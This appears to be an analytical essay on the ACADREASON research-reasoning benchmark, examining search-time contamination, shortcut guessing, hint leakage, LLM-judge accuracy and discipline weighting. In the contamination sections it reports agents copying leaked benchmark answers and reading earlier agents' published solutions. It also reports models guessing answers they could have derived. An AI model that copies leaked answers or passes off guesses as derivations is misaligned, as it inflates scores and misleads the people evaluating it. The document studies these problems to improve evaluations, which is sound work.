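| Model | Agent | Pass rate: alone | Pass rate: agent | Checklist score: alone | Checklist score: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OAgents | 16 | 34 | 40.5 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini Deep Research | 2 | 28 | 22.3 | 53.4 |
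| o3 | o3 Deep Research | 4 | 14 | 33.4 | 47.1 |

The other five agents had pass rates between 0 and 20. OAgents, the best of the eight, shares several authors with the benchmark.

The team attributes the agents' gain to their use of search to fill gaps in the models' academic knowledge. But the agents may instead have found the source papers. The team's rules require solvers to work "without access to the original text" but also let them use search tools, and *ACADREASON* mentions no measures to keep agents away from the papers. Part of the gain could also be unrelated to search, since an agent takes more steps on each question than a model that answers directly.

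In the experiment with hints, GPT-5's pass rate stayed at 16 with the background hint but rose to 24 with the definitions, 34 with the method, and 40 with all three. This suggests that the method was the most useful piece of missing information. OAgents' pass rate was also 34, the same as GPT-5's with the method hint. An agent could have learned a suitable method from earlier literature, but the source paper is the most obvious place to find it.

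The computer science results suggest the same thing. No single type of hint enabled GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass any of the ten questions. With search, OAgents passed three and Gemini Deep Research passed four, so they may have found more than a hint would have given them. With only ten questions, this is tentative evidence at best.

In a case study, the team instead attributes the agents' lead to deeper reasoning, not knowledge. On the question about "counterfeit" design patents, OAgents met all four checklist items and GPT-5 met two. But one of the items GPT-5 missed was the lobbying strategy. A solver is more likely to read about what particular people did than to deduce it.

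Search logs could show whether an agent had opened the source paper, a preprint or a summary before it reached its answer. They would need to contain every query, the address and text of every page the agent opened, and any draft answers. *ACADREASON* includes no such logs. Its abstract in the ICLR proceedings announces the release of code and data but doesn't mention logs.

### How often agents find leaked answers

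Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam and recorded every source the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions, the sources included a copy of the exam on Hugging Face. The exam's organisers restrict access to their own copy, but other users had re-uploaded it without restrictions. In one case, an agent calculated an answer, found the official one and switched to it. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 percentage points, which would change the total score by about half a point.

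This makes the problem look minor, but the researchers' program recognised only Hugging Face addresses, so it could not have noticed an agent reading a journal article. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on any website and distinguished three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or a site that hosts test questions. A program detects this by comparing addresses with a list of patterns.
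- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or specific context, but not the answer. A program measures the longest passage that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this judgement. It must find a long word-for-word match with the question and the correct answer paired with it.

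The model caught 83% of explicit answer leaks, with no false alarms, on a sample that people had also labelled. Wang and colleagues then ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. The percentages of leaked answers below are calculated from their published counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found (% of questions) | Accuracy: all questions (%) | Accuracy: answer found (%) | Accuracy: context but no answer (%) |
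|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 87.3 | 94.9 | 61.7 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 88.9 | 60.0 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 91.3 | 97.1 | 68.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 100 | 0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 73.9 | no cases |

Wang and colleagues report that agents are over 95% accurate after finding a leaked answer, regardless of the task's difficulty, but accuracy on MedXpertQA was only 74%. The effect is still large, since on MedQA the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time just before it found the leaked answer and 90% of the time one step later.

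Their estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% is less well supported. It seems to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and on the 77 whose search results never pointed to a benchmark (20.8%). Those 77 questions may have been harder. The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149, which can account for at most two points of the difference. On MedMCQA, leaked answers added about 2.5 points if the affected questions were as hard as the rest, and more if they were harder.

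Finding the context without the answer did not consistently help. On MedMCQA, which has most of these cases, accuracy was 61.7%, far below the average. Wang and colleagues suggest that such pages give partial or misleading clues. The agent may also have searched longer on hard questions and so found more of these pages. But on four benchmarks, an agent that had found the context was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any later step.

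### Where a source paper fits

Wang and colleagues list the original article behind a question as an example of question context. That classification fits an article that supplies the question's setting but not its answer. An *ACADREASON* source paper contains the whole answer, so it has the same effect as explicit answer leakage, and the weak results for question context are no reassurance.

However, an agent could read the entire source paper and still count as uncontaminated, because the three detection methods would probably miss it. A journal's address is not on the list of suspicious patterns, and the article doesn't repeat the question's wording. The judging model's instructions also classify literature that helps an agent deduce the answer as legitimate.

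Search agents can find the source of a benchmark built from public documents. Valyu, an agent that searches curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. It did find them for many PubMedQA questions, which come from PubMed abstracts. Wang and colleagues report 65 of 100 in their appendix but 78% in their main text. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write software documentation, using changes that real projects have already published. In an earlier version, agents retrieved the published change in 31% of runs, even though the benchmark's developers had tried to disguise where each task came from. *ACADREASON* describes no such disguise, and some of its questions nearly repeat the title of the source paper.

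### Supplying a correct or an incorrect answer

Even a log that records a leaked answer doesn't prove that the agent needed it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, therefore built AcquaBench, which tests the same model on the same question under three conditions. In the clean condition, the model can consult only the material the benchmark permits. In the second, the researchers add a sentence to one of the sources, stating the correct answer. In the third, they add the same sentence with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. If the model's success depends on the answer it finds, it should score higher with the correct sentence than with the wrong one.

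They used 135 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from Wikipedia, and gave the models four ways of reaching the sources.

| Model | Clean (%) | Correct answer supplied (%) | Incorrect answer supplied (%) | Correct minus incorrect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 19.1 |

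The last column combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one. For Llama, 18 of the 25.9 points are gains over the clean condition and the rest are losses.

In another test, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources. One source stated that a film was dedicated to a person identified only by a code, and the other gave the name behind the code. Correct information still beat incorrect information, by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. But a detector that looked for a single source containing both the question's words and the answer now did worse than guessing. Answers from research papers can be split in the same way, for example between an abstract that states a theorem and lecture slides that outline its proof.

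Leaks can also hide differences between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller by 5.0 points in the clean condition. When both had access to the correct answer, the larger model trailed by 0.6 points, a difference well within what chance could produce.

AcquaBench can't show how often agents find answers on the real web, because the researchers planted the answers. It also covers only short factual questions and fairly small models. But its design would suit research questions. An evaluator could give an agent the 2016 draft of the auction paper, a copy with an altered formula for τ, or neither. An agent that merely copied would repeat the altered formula, while one that checked the derivation should notice the error.

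### What the remedies cost

Cutting off internet access is the most reliable way to make premise 3 true. MathArena does this, and *DoGBench* now does too, although its developers acknowledge that documentation agents benefit from internet access in ordinary use. Removing search is a greater loss for *ACADREASON*, which is also meant to test how well agents acquire knowledge. Researchers read other people's work, and a score without search doesn't show how well an agent would find and use that work.

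Blocking particular pages preserves more of that work but can require a long list. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built tasks from five machine-learning papers and blocked 160 addresses, including preprints, conference proceedings, copies on other sites and authors' own pages. At that rate, the 50 *ACADREASON* papers would need about 1,600 blocked addresses. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools for large workloads, also uses a blocklist. Its developers acknowledged that the list might be incomplete and had a language model check all 60 runs for leaks.

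General rules are easier to maintain. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) blocked dataset pages, code repositories and any search or address containing a benchmark's name. Before the blocks, one agent tried to reach such material in 11.2% of its runs. With the blocks in place, its total score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. Its accuracy on those runs fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, so it could evidently solve nearly half of those questions without the leak. But these rules would not stop an agent from opening a journal article, and blocking whole sites such as GitHub also removes legitimate material.

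Some evaluators instead limit searches to pages from before a certain date. This works poorly even for news. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used date filters to search for material on forecasting questions about past events. The results still revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, partly because websites had updated old articles or given wrong dates. For a question from a paper, the cutoff must also be earlier than the paper's first draft. Hiding the auction result would mean excluding everything since 2015, including a decade of legitimate research. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a fixed, dated copy of the web. A benchmark builder could also remove the source paper and its restatements from that copy. Agents would still have to search for useful material, but only within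 the builder's collection.

People can also check each page a model opens. For *RMA* (2026), a system of agents for research mathematics, a reviewer examined every web page the agents opened while working on the First Proof problems and rejected any that contained, summarised or pointed to the known solution. This keeps most of the realism of open search, but it takes a lot of expert time and depends on the reviewer's view of how much help is too much. The developers switched search off for another set of problems.

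Publishing the search logs lets others count leaks and recalculate the scores. It doesn't restrict the agent or prevent leaks. Han and colleagues released their logs, as did Garikaparthi and colleagues. Developers of commercial agents often reveal only a summary and a list of web addresses, which makes such checks harder. Published logs can also cause leaks, because they contain questions and worked answers. Pang and colleagues found agents reading earlier agents' solutions online, so anyone who publishes logs should keep them out of reach of agents that take the test later.

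The most informative next step for *ACADREASON* would be to rerun OAgents with the 50 papers and all known copies blocked, and to publish the logs. If its pass rate stayed near 34, the OPPO team's explanation would look much stronger. A fall to around 16 would suggest that the agent's advantage came mostly from reading the answers.

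## Whether a correct answer shows reasoning

Premises 1 to 3 hold if the model never saw the source paper in training and can't look it up during the test. Premise 4 is that a correct answer then requires reasoning. This depends on what other ways the model could have reached the answer and how much of the answer is already in the question. Premise 5 is that the reference answer and the grading are right. In law and philosophy, the reference answer is one author's thesis, so it is hard even to say what it would mean for that answer to be right.

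### Four routes to the same answer

In the mathematics example in *ACADREASON*, the task is to find which lists of numbers a certain device can sort. The device can sort 1 of the possible lists of one number, 2 of those with two numbers, 5 of those with three and 13 of those with four. The source paper proves that the count continues through every other Fibonacci number (34, 89 and so on).

A model could derive this by working out which lists are sortable and matching each one with an object that is easier to count. A specialist would know a suitable object, the Motzkin path, which goes up, down or level at each step and never falls below its starting height. That knowledge saves a lot of time, but the specialist still has to find the matching. Another solver might test all the lists of up to four numbers, recognise the counts 1, 2, 5 and 13, and guess the rest of the sequence. Mathematicians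 often start this way, but they then need a proof.

A model can also get the count without doing any mathematics, because the question states that "the counting sequence is the odd-indexed Fibonacci numbers" and names Motzkin paths as the way to prove it. A response that only repeats this lacks the proof the checklist requires, so the grader has to check whether any proof given is sound.

Of the 21 checklist items that *ACADREASON* prints for its five sample questions, two (one in philosophy and one in economics) contain only what is already in the question, and two others (the Fibonacci item and one in computer science) partly repeat it. This fault seems to be common. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the grading criteria in earlier datasets of research questions could be inferred from the question alone. They reduced the share to 3.7% by writing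 each question from a paper's aims and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experiments. For MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues use a model to check whether each question reveals or hints at its answer.

### How often a correct answer is a guess

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models reach correct answers by shortcuts. They count an answer as a shortcut if the model used guessing, numerical search or trial and error in place of the step the problem is meant to test, and never showed that the answer must be right. A method that merely differs from the official solution does not count, and neither does trying every possibility when the model has shown there are no others.

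Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers then built a detector that takes a majority vote of three language models. It agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time. They applied it to 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The share of correct answers that the detector flagged as shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Counting both right and wrong solutions, it flagged 2.2% on textbook problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

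Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts the specialists found. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions the specialists considered sound. If a share *p* of solutions are really shortcuts, a detector with these error rates flags 0.61*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*), which is more than *p* whenever *p* is below about 30%. The figures for most of the stronger models are below 30%, so they could be too high. The false-alarm rate must vary, though, since the detector flagged so few textbook solutions.

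One of the paper's examples is also debatable. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, to estimate their size, then tested nearby primes until the product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut, but a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer.

In a more informative experiment, they told three models to derive each answer rigorously or admit that they couldn't. Under the strictest version of these instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that the detector classified as shortcuts. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9%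 to 56.2%, so models sometimes guess at problems they could have solved properly.

Guessing is a bigger risk for benchmarks that ask only for a short final answer, such as RealMath and part of MathArena. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that such questions allow shortcuts and guesses. Newer models may make guesses easier to identify by labeling them. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers and presented all of them as guesses. A benchmark could give no credit for any answer the model labels a guess, even if it is correct.

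*ACADREASON* is less exposed to guessing because it requires the derivation and grades it. Nwadike and colleagues recommend assessing whether intermediate steps are valid and whether the model used them to reach its answer. A written solution can provide evidence only that the steps are valid, because a model may guess a formula and then construct an argument for it.

### What the hints added

The OPPO team ran an experiment with hints to find out what the models lacked. The table covers five of the ten models, and each cell gives the pass rate followed by the checklist score.

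| Hints given | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-oss | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 40.5 | 4 / 33.4 | 4 / 32.2 | 0 / 21.0 | 2 / 15.9 |
| Background | 16 / 42.5 | 12 / 38.0 | 14 / 40.5 | 2 / 26.3 | 4 / 25.1 |
| Definitions | 24 / 50.9 | 10 / 48.9 | 10 / 42.3 | 0 / 29.9 | 4 / 26.1 |
| Method | 34 / 64.3 | 28 / 56.2 | 16 / 52.2 | 8 / 42.8 | 4 / 38.5 |
| All three | 40 / 67.8 | 26 / 60.8 | 22 / 58.5 | 20 / 51.6 | 6 / 44.1 |

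The method hint raised all ten models' checklist scores more than either of the other hints did. The OPPO team concludes that the benchmark mainly tests mastery of methods. The result doesn't establish this, because some of the method hints contain much more than methods.

In the philosophy example, the method hint states that people who justify themselves to each other aim at shared moral understanding. The second checklist item is almost exactly the same point, although the team told its annotators to keep conclusions and direct answers out of the hints. GPT-5's checklist score in philosophy rose from 56.6 to 90.6 with method hints, and some of that rise may come from copying the hints.

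Background hints can have the same fault, because the annotators took them from the papers' introductions, where philosophers usually state their thesis. With these hints, GPT-5 met 11 more checklist items in philosophy and three fewer in the other four disciplines combined.

The method hint for the auction question, which reveals the break-even condition, is harder to classify. Looking for a bidder who just breaks even is a standard technique in auction theory, so the hint partly supplies knowledge. But applying that technique to a lone participant is the central step of the proof, so the hint also supplies part of the reasoning. If the model scores higher with the hint, the score can't show whether it had lacked the knowledge or the reasoning.

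More specific hints could help show whether models failed to think of a method or failed to find the central step. One group of runs would receive only the name of a textbook technique, such as Bayes' rule or the winner's curse, and a second would also receive the central step. A control group would receive a method hint of similar length from an unrelated paper in the same field. If the name alone produced most of the gain, the models could probably use the method but had not thought of it. If they improved only when given the central step, they had been unable to find it themselves.

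Even with all three hints, GPT-5 failed 30 of the 50 questions, but some failures may come from the grading. The philosophy scores are consistent with a total of 53 checklist items across ten questions. With method hints, GPT-5 met 48 of the items but passed only four questions. The five missed items can affect at most five questions, so at least one of its six failed responses met every item on its checklist. DeepSeek-R1 also met 48 items but passed only two questions, so at least three of its eight failed responses met every item. Either the pass rate depends on details of the reference answer that the annotators didn't consider important enough to list, or the grader was inconsistent.

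### A theorem or one author's thesis

In mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics, solvers can use different proofs but should reach equivalent results. The computer science example concerns a data structure that returns a value of *v* bits for each of *n* keys without storing the keys themselves. The question is how much space it needs beyond the *nv* bits for the values. If users only add keys and never delete them, the answer is, up to a constant factor,

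*n* + *n* × max(0, log(log *n* / *v*))

A grader can compare a response with this formula. But the checklist also requires the results for three specific sizes of *v*, including (log *n*) to the power 0.99. Although those results follow from the formula, a solver has no reason to choose the exponent 0.99 and could lose credit for that item despite giving a complete answer.

If a mathematical answer differs from the expected one, people can check which is right. In *Gödel Test* (2025), researchers gave GPT-5 five conjectures. For one, GPT-5 derived a different result that refuted the researchers' conjecture but still solved the problem. A grader who compared the response only with the conjecture would have marked it wrong.

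No such check can settle the philosophy question, "Why shared moral understanding is important?" Suppose a model argues that an apology should above all restore the victim's standing, and that this doesn't require both people to understand the wrong in the same way. If the model describes the source paper's position fairly before rejecting it, its answer might do well on the checklist, because two of the items require only that the answer include a certain view. The answer would still fail overall because it contradicts the reference answer. Neither the checklist score nor the pass rate measures how well the model argues.

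The law question, on "Schrödinger's citizenship", is about the legal roots of the problem and its effect on human rights. But three of the four printed checklist items require an answer to propose particular reforms, so a thorough answer to the question as written could meet only one item if it proposed none. One of these reforms is to stop courts from interpreting other countries' nationality laws. A lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite, that a court deciding an asylum claim must be able to work out whether the applicant has a second nationality. Otherwise it might have to rely on a government with reasons to lie. A model that argued this would miss the item and fail the question.

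German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, though they may give a weak argument fewer points. Nagl (2026), who explains this rule in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, found no study that had tested an automatic grader on defensible solutions that differ from the reference. In one benchmark of German case solutions, the LLM judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different path from the one in the reference solution.

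Experts can also compare legal answers without treating any of them as the correct one. Salinas et al. (2026) had 16 US law professors write and judge answers to 40 questions on contract law. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. Writing these short answers for students is much easier than developing the thesis of a law review article, but the result still suggests that a low score on *ACADREASON* need not mean weak legal reasoning.

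### The case for checklists

Checklists make grading more consistent. Nagl describes a study in which GPT-5 graded student answers from four US law exams. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's marking scheme, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a simpler prompt. Yes-or-no items also work better than partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), GPT-5's agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 to 0.73 on yes-or-no items and 0.54 to 0.55 when there was a middle grade. A checklist also shows where a response lost points, so others can dispute the decision.

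Not all the evidence favours checklists. In another study that Nagl reviews, lawyers judged answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, but their checklist scores barely reflected it. However, the quality levels were artificial, and real answers differ more in which issues they cover, which checklists record well.

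The main problem with the law and philosophy checklists in *ACADREASON* is that they require particular conclusions. Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument, whatever its result, and sending unforeseen solutions to a human examiner. In the citizenship example, a checklist item could require the response to take a position on whether foreign courts may interpret nationality laws and to answer the main objection. Grading this would be harder than checking for a specific proposal, but it would test reasoning better.

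### How accurate the LLM judge is

GPT-5 mini grades the responses and has to write a short justification for each grade. Its instructions mention hints to help with the grading, but the listed inputs don't include any. *ACADREASON* reports no comparison with human graders, so GPT-5 mini's error rate on these questions is unknown.

On other benchmarks, the accuracy of LLM judges depends heavily on the task. MathArena's judge only checks whether two short answers are equivalent, such as *n*²/4 + 1 and (*n*² + 4)/4. When Dekoninck and colleagues tried it on all earlier editions, it graded 99.65% of responses correctly.

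LLM judges do worse on longer answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, the LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers, while the human raters accepted 72.0%. At the same error rate, about six of a model's 50 pass-or-fail grades on *ACADREASON* would be wrong, which is nearly as many as the eight questions passed by the best model without web search.

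Judges can also be too generous, especially with proofs. For *QEDBench*, experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours evaluating over 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Many of the seven LLM judges gave high marks to proofs that looked polished but had serious logical errors, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the solutions. A judge may also reach the correct verdict without finding the error. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models are very good at guessing whether a proof is correct but much worse at justifying the verdict. This matters for the mathematics and economics questions, where several checklist items require a proof.

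Nagl reports a similar problem in law. A model judge with the official criteria and solution gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments from a Polish professional exam, but the examining committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. Since model judges are too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, correcting the *ACADREASON* scores requires checking a sample by hand.

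Human grades would be an imperfect standard. *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of its three LLM judges had a kappa of about 0.60 with experts, and pairs of experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. On a German mock law exam described by Nagl, 15 or 16 people graded each paper using the same model solution. The highest and lowest grades for a paper differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

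Several LLM judges together may not represent the range of expert opinion. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with three examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split among several coherent readings, but the models reproduced only the majority one.

The choice of judge could also favour some models. Dekoninck and colleagues list a preference for their own output among the known biases of LLM judges. The judge here, GPT-5 mini, is made by OpenAI, as are the three models with the highest checklist scores without web search. Those models may have given the best answers. Regrading the responses with another company's judge would help to settle this and cost little.

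### What peer review guarantees

A model can also lose points because the source paper is wrong. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search for objective errors in 2,500 papers from three leading peer-reviewed machine-learning venues. It flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. Most were minor, such as a wrong symbol in a formula. It flagged potentially serious errors, which could change a result or mislead a reader, in 23.8% of papers from the ICLR conference, 30.8% from NeurIPS and 36.0% from the journal TMLR.

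These percentages count what the program flagged. The researchers checked 316 of the reported errors by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the program found 60% of them, so it probably misses many real ones. An error in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false, so the answer key for a question about the final result may still be correct. But a model graded against a checklist that requires the faulty step would lose marks for avoiding it.

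Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated search on more than 65,000 arXiv mathematics papers and reported error rates between 3.6% and 13.6%, depending on the field. Not all of those papers had been peer reviewed, but peer review also misses some errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test of how well models find errors in mathematics papers, and notes that such errors can survive refereeing for years and mislead later work.

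Neither set of error rates applies directly to the journals in *ACADREASON*, but even a few wrong reference answers would matter more as models improve. Two wrong answers among the 50 would hardly have affected the ranking in 2025, when every model failed most of the questions. If a model passed 44, however, they could account for two of its six failures.

What reviewers check also varies by discipline. Referees for mathematics journals are supposed to follow the proofs, which is one reason review takes so long. Reviewers for a conference such as SODA have only a few months and may not check every detail of a long proof. Economics journals often put theory papers through several rounds of revision. Philosophy referees consider whether an argument is original and competent, and may recommend a paper whose conclusion they disagree with.

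Students edit most US law reviews, including the *Harvard Law Review*, which published two of the four law articles that *ACADREASON* lists. They choose the articles and check the citations closely, but they are rarely specialists in the subject. The other two articles come from the *International & Comparative Law Quarterly*, which uses peer review. Neither process is meant to establish that an author's proposals are right, and the same journal may later publish an article arguing the opposite. In law and philosophy, then, a reference answer can be right only in the sense that it reports the author's view accurately.

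## Balance between the five disciplines

Premise 6 is that a total score across several disciplines represents reasoning in general. This can be false even if every question is new to the model, well written and correctly graded, because the total also depends on which questions the builder chose and how much each one counts.

A benchmark can be balanced by having the same number of questions in each discipline, by giving each discipline the same weight in the total score, or by fairly representing what people in each discipline work on. *ACADREASON* has equal numbers of questions, but its checklist score gives some disciplines more than twice the weight of others, and its known source papers come from small parts of their fields.

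### Scores by discipline

Each discipline has ten questions. An appendix to the paper gives the number as five, but pass rates within a discipline mostly differ by multiples of ten percentage points, and a copy of the released data, *Acadreason benchmark*, lists ten philosophy questions.

The table shows the results for GPT-5, the best model without web search, and for OAgents, the search agent that runs on it. The paper does not report the item counts and weights, so they are calculated from its published percentages, as explained below.

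| Discipline | Checklist items | Weight in checklist score (%) | GPT-5: pass rate | GPT-5: checklist score | OAgents: pass rate | OAgents: checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 111 | 28.1 | 0 | 13.5 | 30 | 55.0 |
| Economics | 76 | 19.2 | 20 | 46.1 | 30 | 63.2 |
| Law | 48 | 12.2 | 40 | 52.1 | 50 | 68.8 |
| Mathematics | 107 | 27.1 | 0 | 51.4 | 50 | 75.7 |
| Philosophy | 53 | 13.4 | 20 | 56.6 | 10 | 64.2 |

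GPT-5's low score in computer science is typical. None of the 11 models without search passed any computer science question, and all 19 models and agents had a higher checklist score in philosophy than in computer science.

The OPPO team concludes from the checklist scores that computer science and economics are the hardest disciplines. Judged by pass rates, however, mathematics seems harder than economics, since the 11 models together passed three economics questions and only one mathematics question. GPT-5 met about half the checklist items in both law and mathematics, but passed four law questions and no mathematics questions.

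The length of the answers may explain part of this. Law checklists average about five items and mathematics checklists about 11. If a model had an even chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, it would meet all five once in 32 attempts and all 11 once in 2,048. In practice, a model that can work through a problem will meet many of its items together, so the difference is smaller, but a longer reference answer still gives a response more ways to fall short.

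### Why the philosophy scores are higher

A higher score in philosophy may reflect what the checklist items require rather than an easier subject or better reasoning by the models. Many philosophy items require only that a response mention a topic, sometimes one already named in the question. For example, one question asks how "patchwork ethnography", a way of doing fieldwork in short visits, helps researchers with other responsibilities. The first item on its checklist is whether the answer includes perspectives on patchwork ethnography. Another question is about Ugandan women who pay their own brideprice, and one of its items is whether the answer discusses this practice.

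Computer science items tend to be much more demanding. In a question on sampling from a stream of data, a response earns credit for the first item only if it gives an integral formula, the right conditions on its terms and a correct interpretation.

At least one computer science item also looks like a mistake. The question is about spanners, thinned-out versions of a network that keep distances roughly the same. Its first checklist item requires a definition of "the free energy function related to factor graphs", which has no obvious connection with the problem and may belong to another paper. If so, even a perfect solution would lose that point.

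The philosophy checklists can be strict. One question reads, in full, "What is the relation between liberalism and socialism?" At least three of its six checklist items require the philosopher John Rawls's replies to particular criticisms by Marx, although the question mentions neither man, so a good general essay could miss half the points.

The experiment with hints also suggests this. Method hints raised the checklist score by an average of 37 points in philosophy and 16 in computer science across ten models, leaving out Qwen3 because its score without hints is uncertain. The OPPO team found a similar pattern over all types of hint, and concluded that the humanities depend more on outside knowledge while computer science and mathematics need deeper reasoning. But copying a thesis from a philosophy hint is easier than completing a proof from a description of the method.

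With web search, OAgents scored 41.5 points higher than GPT-5 in computer science but only 7.6 points higher in philosophy, which reduced the gap between the two disciplines from 43 points to nine. If the computer science questions mainly tested deep reasoning, search should not have helped so much, unless the agent found the source papers or closely related work.

Human scores, which *ACADREASON* does not report, would help separate these explanations. Specialists could answer questions in their own field without seeing the papers, and the same grader could mark their responses. If philosophers met 60% of their checklist items and computer scientists only 15%, the models' scores would mostly reflect the checklists.

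### How much each discipline counts

Every checklist item counts equally, so a discipline's weight is its share of the 395 items. The item counts in the table above are inferred from the published percentages. In law, for example, GPT-5 scored 52.1% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.4%, which correspond to 25 and 5 items out of 48.

These counts fit 14 of the 19 rows of results exactly. The exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4 and four agents, perhaps because some of their responses were missing. WebThinker, one of these agents, has pass rates of 22% in computer science and 11% in philosophy, which fit two out of nine questions and one out of nine.

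The released data confirm the count of 53 for philosophy, whose ten checklists have four to seven items each. For computer science, the copy shows only the first six questions, which have 52 items in total. If the total of 111 is right, the remaining four questions have 59 items, more than all ten philosophy questions together. The copy does not show the economics, law or mathematics questions, so those counts are based on the percentages alone.

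With these weights, the overall checklist score is

0.281 × computer science + 0.192 × economics + 0.122 × law + 0.271 × mathematics + 0.134 × philosophy

Computer science and mathematics therefore account for 55% of the total. A ten-point improvement in computer science raises the total by 2.8 points, and the same improvement in law raises it by 1.2.

One could argue that a solution with more steps deserves more credit, and the OPPO team intended longer checklists for more complex problems. But a checklist's length also depends on how finely an annotator divides the answer, as with the separate item for special cases of the data-structure formula.

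Giving each discipline a weight of 20% changes the scores as follows:

| Model or agent | Published checklist score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| o3 | 33.4 | 37.5 |
| GPT-oss | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.0 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.3 | 25.4 |

Every score rises because computer science, the worst discipline for most models, counts for less. The order also changes. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch overtakes GPT-oss because it scores 21 points higher in law and only slightly lower in computer science, mathematics and philosophy. Kimi K2 overtakes GPT-4.1 for similar reasons. The overall difference within each pair is small enough to be due to chance, so the new order is no more reliable than the old one.

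### What ten questions can show

Small samples make the scores for single disciplines very uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain why the usual error bars understate this uncertainty. The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* questions is usually calculated as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When a model fails all ten questions, both *p* and the standard error are zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never solve such a question. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

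For simple pass rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. The Wilson interval runs between the two values of

{*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)]} / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. GPT-5 passed four of the ten law questions, so *p* is 0.4 and *n* is 10, and the formula gives 0.43 ± 0.26. Its true pass rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. For economics and philosophy, where it passed two, the interval is about 6% to 51%. For computer science and mathematics it is 0% to 28%.

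Even four passes in law and none in mathematics is weak evidence of a real difference between the two. If GPT-5 were equally likely to pass each of the 20 questions and passed four, all four would be in the same discipline about 9% of the time.

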